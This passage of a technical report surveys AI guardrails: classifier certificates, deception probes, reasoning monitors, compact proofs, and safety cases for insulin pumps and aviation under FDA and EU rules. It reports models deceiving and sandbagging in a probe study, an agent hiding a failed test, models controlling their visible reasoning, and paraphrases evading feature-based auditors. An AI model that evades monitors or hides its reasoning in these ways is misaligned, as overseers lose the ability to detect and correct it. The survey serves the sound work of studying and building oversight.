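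In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to guardrail classifiers, which score how harmful an exchange between a user and a model is. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic language, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, the language model turns the exchange into a vector $x$ of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A final layer then computes the score $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the exchange if the score is above a threshold $\tau$.

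The check has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 exchanges labelled as toxic through the model and record their vectors.
2. Draw a box around the vectors, rotated to fit them closely. In the rotated coordinates, the $i$-th number ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$.
3. Calculate the lowest value that $w \cdot x + b$ takes in the box, with $w$ rotated in the same way:
$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i).$$
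4. If $\sigma(z_{\min}) > \tau$, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise the box has a hole.

This is interval bound propagation through a single neuron, so the bound is exact. Suppose $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 0.5$. If the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest value of $w \cdot x + b$ is $2 - 1 = 1$. The score there is 0.73, which is above $\tau$, so the classifier flags the whole box. If the second number can go up to 3, the lowest value is $2 - 3 = -1$ and the score is 0.27, so the classifier does not flag part of the box.

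Kezins and colleagues found holes for all three classifiers at both thresholds they tried, with a single box and with several smaller ones. The single boxes were certain to have holes because each encloses all 10,000 vectors, including those of exchanges the classifier had already missed, and one miss is enough to guarantee a hole. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. An ordinary test would have found these misses. The smaller boxes can leave out stray points, so their holes are more informative.

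The boxes also describe toxicity poorly. The researchers built single boxes from 9,900 of the exchanges and tested them on 100 others. Llama's box contained only 23% of the new toxic exchanges, so even a box without holes would have guaranteed little. GPT-2's box contained 83% of them but also many benign exchanges. A hole in that box may therefore be a place where the classifier correctly lets harmless text through.

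The researchers' other method replaces the boxes with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the toxic vectors. It calculates the probability that the classifier flags a point drawn at random from the mixture. The table sets this beside an ordinary test on 100 toxic and 100 benign exchanges, both at the threshold that gave the best balance in that test:

| Classifier | Toxic exchanges flagged | Benign exchanges flagged | Calculated coverage |
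|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 3 | 80% |
| BERT | 86 | 6 | 55% |

Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raises its coverage to 100%, but BERT then flags 59 of the 100 benign exchanges. The classifier that did best in the test doesn't have the best coverage, and BERT's test result differs widely from its coverage. One possible reason is that the fitted distributions don't match the real vectors well. For Llama, the researchers had to ignore correlations between the numbers in each vector because 10,000 examples were too few to estimate them.

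Neither kind of certificate extends to real prompts. If a box has no hole, the classifier will flag any exchange whose vector falls inside it, but nothing proves that the next toxic exchange will fall there. That depends on the underlying language model, which the check doesn't cover, and an attacker will look for wording whose vector falls outside the box. A hole can't be converted back into text, and there may be no prompt that reaches it. Holes still matter because the classifier had already missed known toxic exchanges.

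### Probes as guardrails

A probe has the same form as the final layer of those classifiers, but developers attach it to the working model itself. To detect deception, for example, they would proceed as follows:

1. Collect honest and deceptive responses and label them.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations $h$ at a chosen layer for each token.
3. Fit weights $w$ and $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for deceptive responses and low for honest ones.
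4. Run ordinary conversations through the model and set the threshold so that few of them trigger an alarm.
5. In use, average the score over the tokens of each response, and block the response or send it for review if the average is too high.

The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. A separate language model that reads every exchange can require a large fraction of the computation the main model uses.

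In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested a deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B. The model's tasks included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. The researchers judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, then among a million responses the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

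A second check can remove most of the false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2026, describes a system that combines probes with separate classifiers. Classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic and held up well in more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how well the probes would do alone.

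Google DeepMind also uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. In 2026 János Kramár and colleagues there reported that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, even though the model and the kind of misuse hadn't changed, and that they had to redesign the probes.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can check these steps for signs of a harmful plan. The monitor does not need access to activations. When it raises an alarm, a person can read the text that triggered it, such as an agent's statement that it will hide a failed test from its user, rather than having to interpret a score.

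Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this is becoming less reliable, as models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also found that no other method can yet fully replace this monitoring.

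### Inside and outside the model

A monitor outside the model can respond only when an agent acts. It can block a forbidden bank transfer, but it can't detect that the agent is planning one. A probe inside the network, or a tool that reads the agent's reasoning, might raise an alarm several steps earlier. Either might also catch harm that no rule about actions describes, such as the leak of a customer's password hidden in the wording of a permitted email.

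Internal methods can also address some of the requirements that Hong and colleagues couldn't turn into code. No `if` statement can detect whether an airline assistant has made something up, but developers can collect invented and accurate answers and train a probe to distinguish them. The probe will make mistakes, as a language model acting as judge would, but they may be different mistakes.

The evidence that a probe works is statistical, so it is limited by the cases tested, and it applies only to the weights the probe was tested on. Retraining can change what a direction in the activations represents, so developers have to test the probe again after each update and may have to fit a new one. If they train the model to avoid setting off the probe, the training may remove the signal without removing the behaviour. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't install a probe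 because it has no access to the activations.

The two kinds of guardrail combine well if the probe can only take permissions away. Suppose an alarm from the probe makes the airline's harness withdraw the cancellation tool until a person has looked at the conversation. The proof that the agent can't cancel a partly flown trip still holds however often the probe is wrong, because withdrawing a tool only removes traces. The proof fails if the probe can also grant permissions, for instance by letting the agent skip a check when the probe classifies the agent's activations as honest.

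### Turning an explanation into a proof

A good explanation of how a network works should make it easier to prove things about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 very small transformers, each trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

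The simplest proof of a model's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million. To find something shorter, the researchers worked out how the models do the task. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next lower one, and then copies whatever it attends to most. Its other parts contribute very little. One shorter proof uses some of these facts to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and derives a bound for all other inputs from them. Further proofs use more of the explanation:

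| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but guarantees much less.

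The loss comes from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. In practice these parts act like small random noise and mostly cancel out. A proof can't rely on this, so it has to cover the case where they all push towards the wrong answer at once. These worst cases compound as components feed into each other, which Gross and colleagues name as a key challenge for the method. The models here have one layer with one attention head.

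The result is also a different kind of guarantee from those for guardrails, since an accuracy of 99.92% still leaves about 13,000 inputs with wrong answers, and an attacker needs only one. Compact proofs may be more useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses them this way, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

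Later work has mostly tried to prove that an explanation stays true when the input changes slightly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits, the small parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. It uses network verifiers to prove that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a region of inputs, and tests this approach on vision models. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both this method and compact proofs still work only on small models.

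*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that decide which earlier words to use. Earlier research had given two heads in GPT-2 the same role, detecting a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues asked whether each head's main target stays the same when the numbers that represent the words change slightly. For the smallest change they tried, they could prove this for one head on all 60 test sentences and for the other head on only one sentence. Inspecting single inputs had not revealed this difference.

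But the changes were tiny. By the researchers' calibration, changes larger than these still covered only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the proofs don't cover any sentence with different wording. The results for several layers are also weaker than a proof because they rely on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor.

Changes in wording are a serious problem for guardrails that rely on explanations of a model's activations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders and similar networks, which translate activations into a short list of features with readable labels. In the paper's example, a request about culturing a pathogen activates features about pathogens, and an auditor reading the labels would block it. When the request is slightly reworded, the strongest features concern workplace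 culture, and the auditor would let it through.

The experiment covered five families of language models. In the worst-affected layer, replacing one word with a synonym preserved only about 40% to 80% of the 20 strongest features, depending on the model. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the share fell to between 10% and 55%.

Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the difference between the translation and the activations it stands for. Retraining an autoencoder for GPT-2 with this check in mind reduced the bound by about 90%. Even so, they could prove that a feature would survive a paraphrase for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. The translation may not be the cause, since GPT-2 itself changed its next word for 21% of the single-word replacements. They checked one layer at a time because the verifiers can't yet handle the full model.

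### Verifying a small network while the system runs

For physical systems, a more practical way to join the two approaches is to verify a small network inside the external monitor. Engineers can train a network to serve as a control barrier function, which is positive inside a safe region and zero on its boundary. The network is useful only if it meets the conditions for a barrier function, and checking them in every possible state takes far more computation as the number of variables grows.

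Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check neural certificates only for states the system could soon reach. At each observation, the monitor calculates a region that contains all of these states, and a verifier tests the barrier function there. If the test fails, the monitor can trigger a fallback. Checking a smaller region can take much less computation. A grid with ten points along each of six dimensions has a million points, while ten points are enough to cover a single path about as long as one side of the grid.

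Each check must leave enough time for the fallback to act. If the fallback needs $h$ seconds and the monitor observes the system every $\varepsilon$ seconds, each check must cover the next $2\varepsilon + h$ seconds and finish within $\varepsilon$ seconds. For example, if a vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop and is observed every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds.

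The monitor works without access to the AI that steers the system, so engineers can replace that AI without retraining the barrier function, as long as the new one passes the checks. However, they need a sound over-approximation of the reachable states. Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on a satellite approaching another spacecraft. The monitor detected violations of the barrier conditions in time and added little computation.

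## Proofs as evidence for certifiers and regulators

A manufacturer that has proved a property of a guardrail still needs permission to sell or operate the system. The certifier or regulator must judge the whole product, including its battery and instructions, as well as the people who will use it. The proof supports one step in that longer argument, and engineers in several industries already use a standard form for such arguments.

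### A safety case for the insulin pump

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In December 2014 the FDA issued non-binding guidance that recommends one for each infusion pump. The newer automated insulin systems belong to a different legal category from these pumps. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, the guidance describes a safety case as claims, evidence, and arguments linking the two. The arguments may be probabilistic, qualitative, or deterministic, and a proof about a guardrail is the deterministic kind.

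The following short safety case for the pump assumes the repaired injector, which accepts a dose only from the source the monitor has selected. It also assumes a takeover at any reading of 7 or above, to allow for a sensor that reads up to one unit low.

```
CLAIM: The pump's dosing does not endanger the patient.
  |
  +-- CLAIM 1: High glucose does not harm the patient.
  |     Argument: a model checker has shown that glucose stays below 9
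  |               with any AI, if the four premises hold.
  |     Evidence: the model, the checker's output, and separate
  |               evidence for each premise.
  |
  +-- CLAIM 2: Low glucose does not harm the patient.
        Argument: the pump withholds insulin early and warns the
                  patient, who then eats.
        Evidence: clinical trials, and tests of how patients respond.
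```

Claim 2 can't rest on a proof about the pump alone, because exercise can lower glucose whatever the pump does. Martin's published check has no counterpart to claim 2, and writing out the safety case makes that gap easy to see. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also recommends making the safety argument about the whole system.

For claim 1, each premise needs its own evidence and an owner, meaning a person or organisation that keeps the evidence up to date:

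| Premise | What it means here | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The AI can reach the injector only through its own channel | Proofs about the operating system kernel, a review of its configuration, attempted break-ins | Software team |
| Environment | Glucose rises by at most one unit per step, and a dose works by the next meal | Clinical measurements for each group of patients and each type of insulin | Clinical team |
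| Monitor | Readings are at most one unit low, and the monitor acts within the step | Sensor tests, timing tests, a proof about the monitor's code | Sensor maker and software team |
| Requirement | A patient whose glucose stays below 9 is safe from high glucose | Review by diabetes specialists | Medical director |

The structure also gives a rough way to add up the remaining doubt. If high glucose harms the patient, then either the proof is wrong or at least one premise is false. Let $q$ be the probability that the proof is wrong and $p_i$ the probability that premise $i$ is false. Then

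$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le q + p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4.$$

This is true even if the premises tend to fail together. Suppose reviewers put the doubt at 0.1% for the proof, 0.5% for the interface, 3% for the environment, 1% for the monitor and 0.5% for the requirement. The total is 5.1%. A flawless proof would only reduce it to 5.0%, while better clinical data that halved the doubt about the environment would reduce it to 3.6%. These figures are invented, and real ones would depend on people's judgement. But the sum helps reviewers decide which evidence to ask for next.

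### Letting an unassured function fly

Aviation has a published standard for this kind of design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), known as F3269-21, comes from an organisation that writes industry standards. ASTM's committee wrote it mainly for drones, but it may also apply to crewed aircraft. It lets designers use a "complex function", such as a machine-learning autopilot, without the evidence that authorities normally expect for aircraft software. In exchange, they surround it with four kinds of assured part:

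| Part | Its job | Counterpart in the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only data that the other parts can trust | None in Martin's model |
| Safety monitor | Watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and selects which function has control | Monitor |
| Switch | Passes on the output of the selected function only | Repaired injector |
| Recovery function | Produces commands intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state | Algorithmic doser |

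Martin's original injector would not qualify as a switch, because it accepts a dose from either source at any time.

Each of the four parts must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain this in *ASTM F3269*, a paper on a draft of the standard's 2021 edition. Some of them, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing and elsewhere, were members of the group that wrote it. If the complex function does a job that would normally require level A, the most demanding level, the parts that guard it need level A too, so the guardrail has to provide the proof that the AI can't.

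The monitor and the recovery function must also work wherever the complex function operates. Suppose a drone's monitor can detect trouble at speeds from 10 to 40 metres per second, and its recovery function works from 15 to 50. The complex function may then fly the drone only between 15 and 40. The designers can widen this range by improving the monitor or the recovery function, but not by improving the complex function.

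F3269-21 distinguishes the limits that the aircraft must never exceed from the earlier thresholds at which the monitor acts. Exceeding a limit counts as a failure of the whole guarded system, even if a bad command from the AI started it. A bad command doesn't count as such a failure if the guardrail keeps the aircraft within the limits.

Under the standard, designers need to present very little evidence about the AI itself. The AI's source code may be unavailable, and one aim of the 2021 edition is to let designers upgrade the AI after certification with few changes to the approval. An appendix by an FAA software specialist describes an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, backed up first by a recovery function and then by a human pilot. Designers may still present evidence about the AI, and Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this evidence could earn partial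 credit.

F3269-21 leaves the choice of verification method open. Designers write its requirements into the aircraft's specification and verify them by "acceptable engineering practices", which could include a formal proof if the aviation authority agrees. DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, sets a precedent by letting developers use formal analysis in place of some tests. F3269-21 doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software, so part of the evidence for the monitor premise has to come from elsewhere.

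### Where an outside guardrail is the right control

F3269-21 explains how to build a guardrail but not when one is enough. Safety engineers at the University of York took up that question in *AI Guardrails*, a white paper introduced in the University of York's *New white paper* (2024). It applies to AI the hierarchy of risk controls, a ranking long used in workplace safety that puts the most dependable controls first. For the insulin pump, the hierarchy might look like this:

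1. *Eliminate the hazard.* Use the fixed dosing rule and leave out the AI.
2. *Substitute something less dangerous.* Let the AI make only small adjustments to the fixed rule's doses.
3. *Add an engineering control.* Put a guardrail around the AI.
4. *Rely on people.* Train patients and warn them when something goes wrong.

A guardrail is only the third choice, so before reviewing a proof about one, a regulator can reasonably ask what patients would lose if the pump had no AI.

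The white paper contrasts two hazards. The first is a stall, in which a drone's wing loses lift because the drone flies too slowly or pitches up too steeply. An outside guardrail suits this hazard well because engineers know the limit before the flight, sensors can measure how close the drone is to it, and lowering the nose corrects the problem quickly.

The other hazard arises when an AI recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The harm from a poor choice of drugs or fluids may appear too late for an outside check to prevent it. As with slow insulin in the pump, a long enough delay leaves no room for the AI to act. A cap could still block an extreme dose, but no simple limit would catch a dose that is within the normal range and wrong for a particular patient. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the design of the AI and from the doctors who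 review its advice.

The white paper also warns against guarding a model with a copy of itself. The copy is likely to have the same blind spots, so it may approve the model's mistakes.

### What the FDA asks of automated insulin dosing

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the legal category for software that calculates insulin doses and sends them to a pump. The agency created the category in December 2019 for a Tandem Diabetes Care product and still uses it, as its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) to Medtronic shows. A companion rule, *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022), covers the pump that receives the commands.

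Neither rule mentions formal proof, but between them they ask for evidence about all four premises:

| Premise | What the FDA's rules ask for |
|---|---|
| Interface | Secure pairing and validated specifications for communication with connected devices |
| Environment | Clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic situations |
| Monitor | Specifications for sensors and pumps, and safe operation when data fall outside the specified range |
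| Requirement | An analysis that traces every hazard to a control that works in the final design |

A manufacturer could use a proof in the hazard analysis to support the claim that one control works, but it would still need the clinical data.

Some of the provisions closely match problems in Martin's model. The pump must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the software, for example by returning to a pre-programmed rate. This covers the case where the AI never answers. The manufacturer must also agree with the makers of connected devices on who handles complaints, reports of harm and investigations, which makes someone legally responsible for some of the premises. The system must record commands, malfunctions and alarms. If glucose reaches a level that the proof ruled out, investigators can use those records to look for the false premise.

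The software may normally take readings only from sensor types that the FDA has cleared. Clearance can't rule out a later manufacturing fault, as the recall of glucose sensors shows, so the evidence about sensors has to stay under review after the pump goes on sale.

### What the EU's AI Act asks

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It says robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. The Act therefore recognises guardrails as one way to comply but doesn't require them, and Article 15 doesn't mention formal proof.

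These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Act affects aircraft indirectly, because EU authorities have to take its requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components.

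The amendments also narrow the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. A safety function must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and optimising performance doesn't count. A manufacturer might therefore argue that a conventional guardrail provides the safety and the AI component only improves performance. That argument wouldn't exempt an AI doser that is itself a medical device requiring outside assessment, since the Act covers such products separately.

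Products of a type already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing the AI could legally count as a significant change, even if the proof covers every AI behind the same interface and so still applies. The manufacturer would then need a new assessment, but could reuse the proof in it.

More detailed technical standards could settle what counts as good evidence of robustness. A system that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI has appeared, on quality management. The others are still in development, so a manufacturer with a formal proof cannot yet use a harmonised standard on robustness to judge how much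 the proof counts.

### International guidance on functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a sensor and switch that stop a machine when someone opens its door. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI controls. Its sections on detecting when to switch away from an AI and on supervising an AI with fixed constraints correspond to a Simplex monitor and a shield, respectively.

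The report also says that AI is hard to verify partly because there may be no specification to check it against. A guardrail avoids part of this problem, since engineers can specify "glucose stays below 9" without specifying the right dose for every patient.

None of TR 5469's section headings concerns formal proof. The report offers only guidance, and Nemko, a certification company, notes that nobody can certify a product against it alone. But the report draws on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which recommends formal proof as one technique for verifying software with demanding safety requirements. The final draft of ISO and IEC's guidance on verifying AI systems, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also includes formal methods, alongside simulation and evaluation. A manufacturer can cite these documents to show that formal analysis is an accepted method, though they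 don't require it.

ISO and IEC may follow TR 5469 with a version that sets requirements. In May 2024, they added the first part of a planned successor, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, to their work programme as a set of requirements.

### What a regulator should ask to see

Since the rules leave the role of proof open, regulators have to decide for themselves what a manufacturer should submit with one. Five items would let a reviewer check the claim instead of taking it on trust:

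1. *The model*, in a form that the reviewer's own computer can run, with the version of the checker. The reviewer can then repeat the proof and change the model to see what breaks.
2. *The property*, in the formal notation and in ordinary language. The manufacturer should add examples of behaviour that the property forbids, and damage the design on purpose to show that the check then fails.
3. *The premises*, including every channel through which the AI can affect anything else.
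4. *The evidence for each premise*, with its date, its owner and the conditions in which someone collected it.
5. *The triggers for re-analysis*, agreed before the product goes on sale.

The second item would have exposed the missing rule about low glucose in Martin's model.

For the pump, the triggers might be these:

| Change or discovery | What to do again |
|---|---|
| New AI, same interface | Trials of how well it doses; the proof still applies |
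| The AI gains a new channel, such as control of the sensor's settings | The interface description and the proof |
| New type of sensor, or reports of false readings | Sensor tests, the takeover threshold and the proof |
| Slower insulin | Clinical measurements, the patient model and the proof |
| Use by children | Clinical measurements, and the proof if glucose can rise faster |
| Glucose departs from the model more often than agreed | The patient model and everything that depends on it |
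| Someone finds an error in the model checker | The proof, with a corrected version |

The same five items would work for a software agent, but the safety case would need more branches. In the three benchmarks that Hong and colleagues examined, code could enforce about three-quarters of the requirements. A company that submitted proofs for those would still need test results for the rest and a list of which requirements were proved and which were tested.

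### The trouble with "proved"

The main objection to using proofs in this way is that the word "proved" can lead people to believe too much. A model checker may have shown only that glucose never reaches 9 in a simplified model of a patient with five rules. By the time this result reaches a sales brochure or a government minister, it may have become "the pump is proved safe". Few officials can read CSP, so many would have to rely on the manufacturer's summary.

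A safety case doesn't automatically prevent this, because the people who write it usually want approval. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved had assumed from the start that it was safe to fly. Early safety cases for infusion pumps also had problems, and an FDA official said they had not been particularly successful (Medtech Insight, *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*, 2010).

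A proof with explicit premises gives outsiders something definite to check. Martin published the full model of the pump, so readers can find the model's gaps from the listing alone. Outsiders can't check a statement such as "our AI has passed extensive testing" in this way unless the company also releases the tests.

This is a good reason to prefer explicit premises, but they help only if someone competent and independent examines them. A company may keep its model secret, or a regulator may have nobody with the time to read it. Even a careful auditor can overlook an unstated premise, so event records and reports of harm remain necessary after approval.

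Regulators could also require applicants to state exactly what they proved and under which assumptions. For example, an applicant should write "We proved that glucose stays below 9 with any AI behind this interface, for patients whose glucose rises by at most one unit per step and sensors that read at most one unit low" rather than "We proved that the pump is safe." A doctor who has never seen a model checker could then object that some patients' glucose rises faster.
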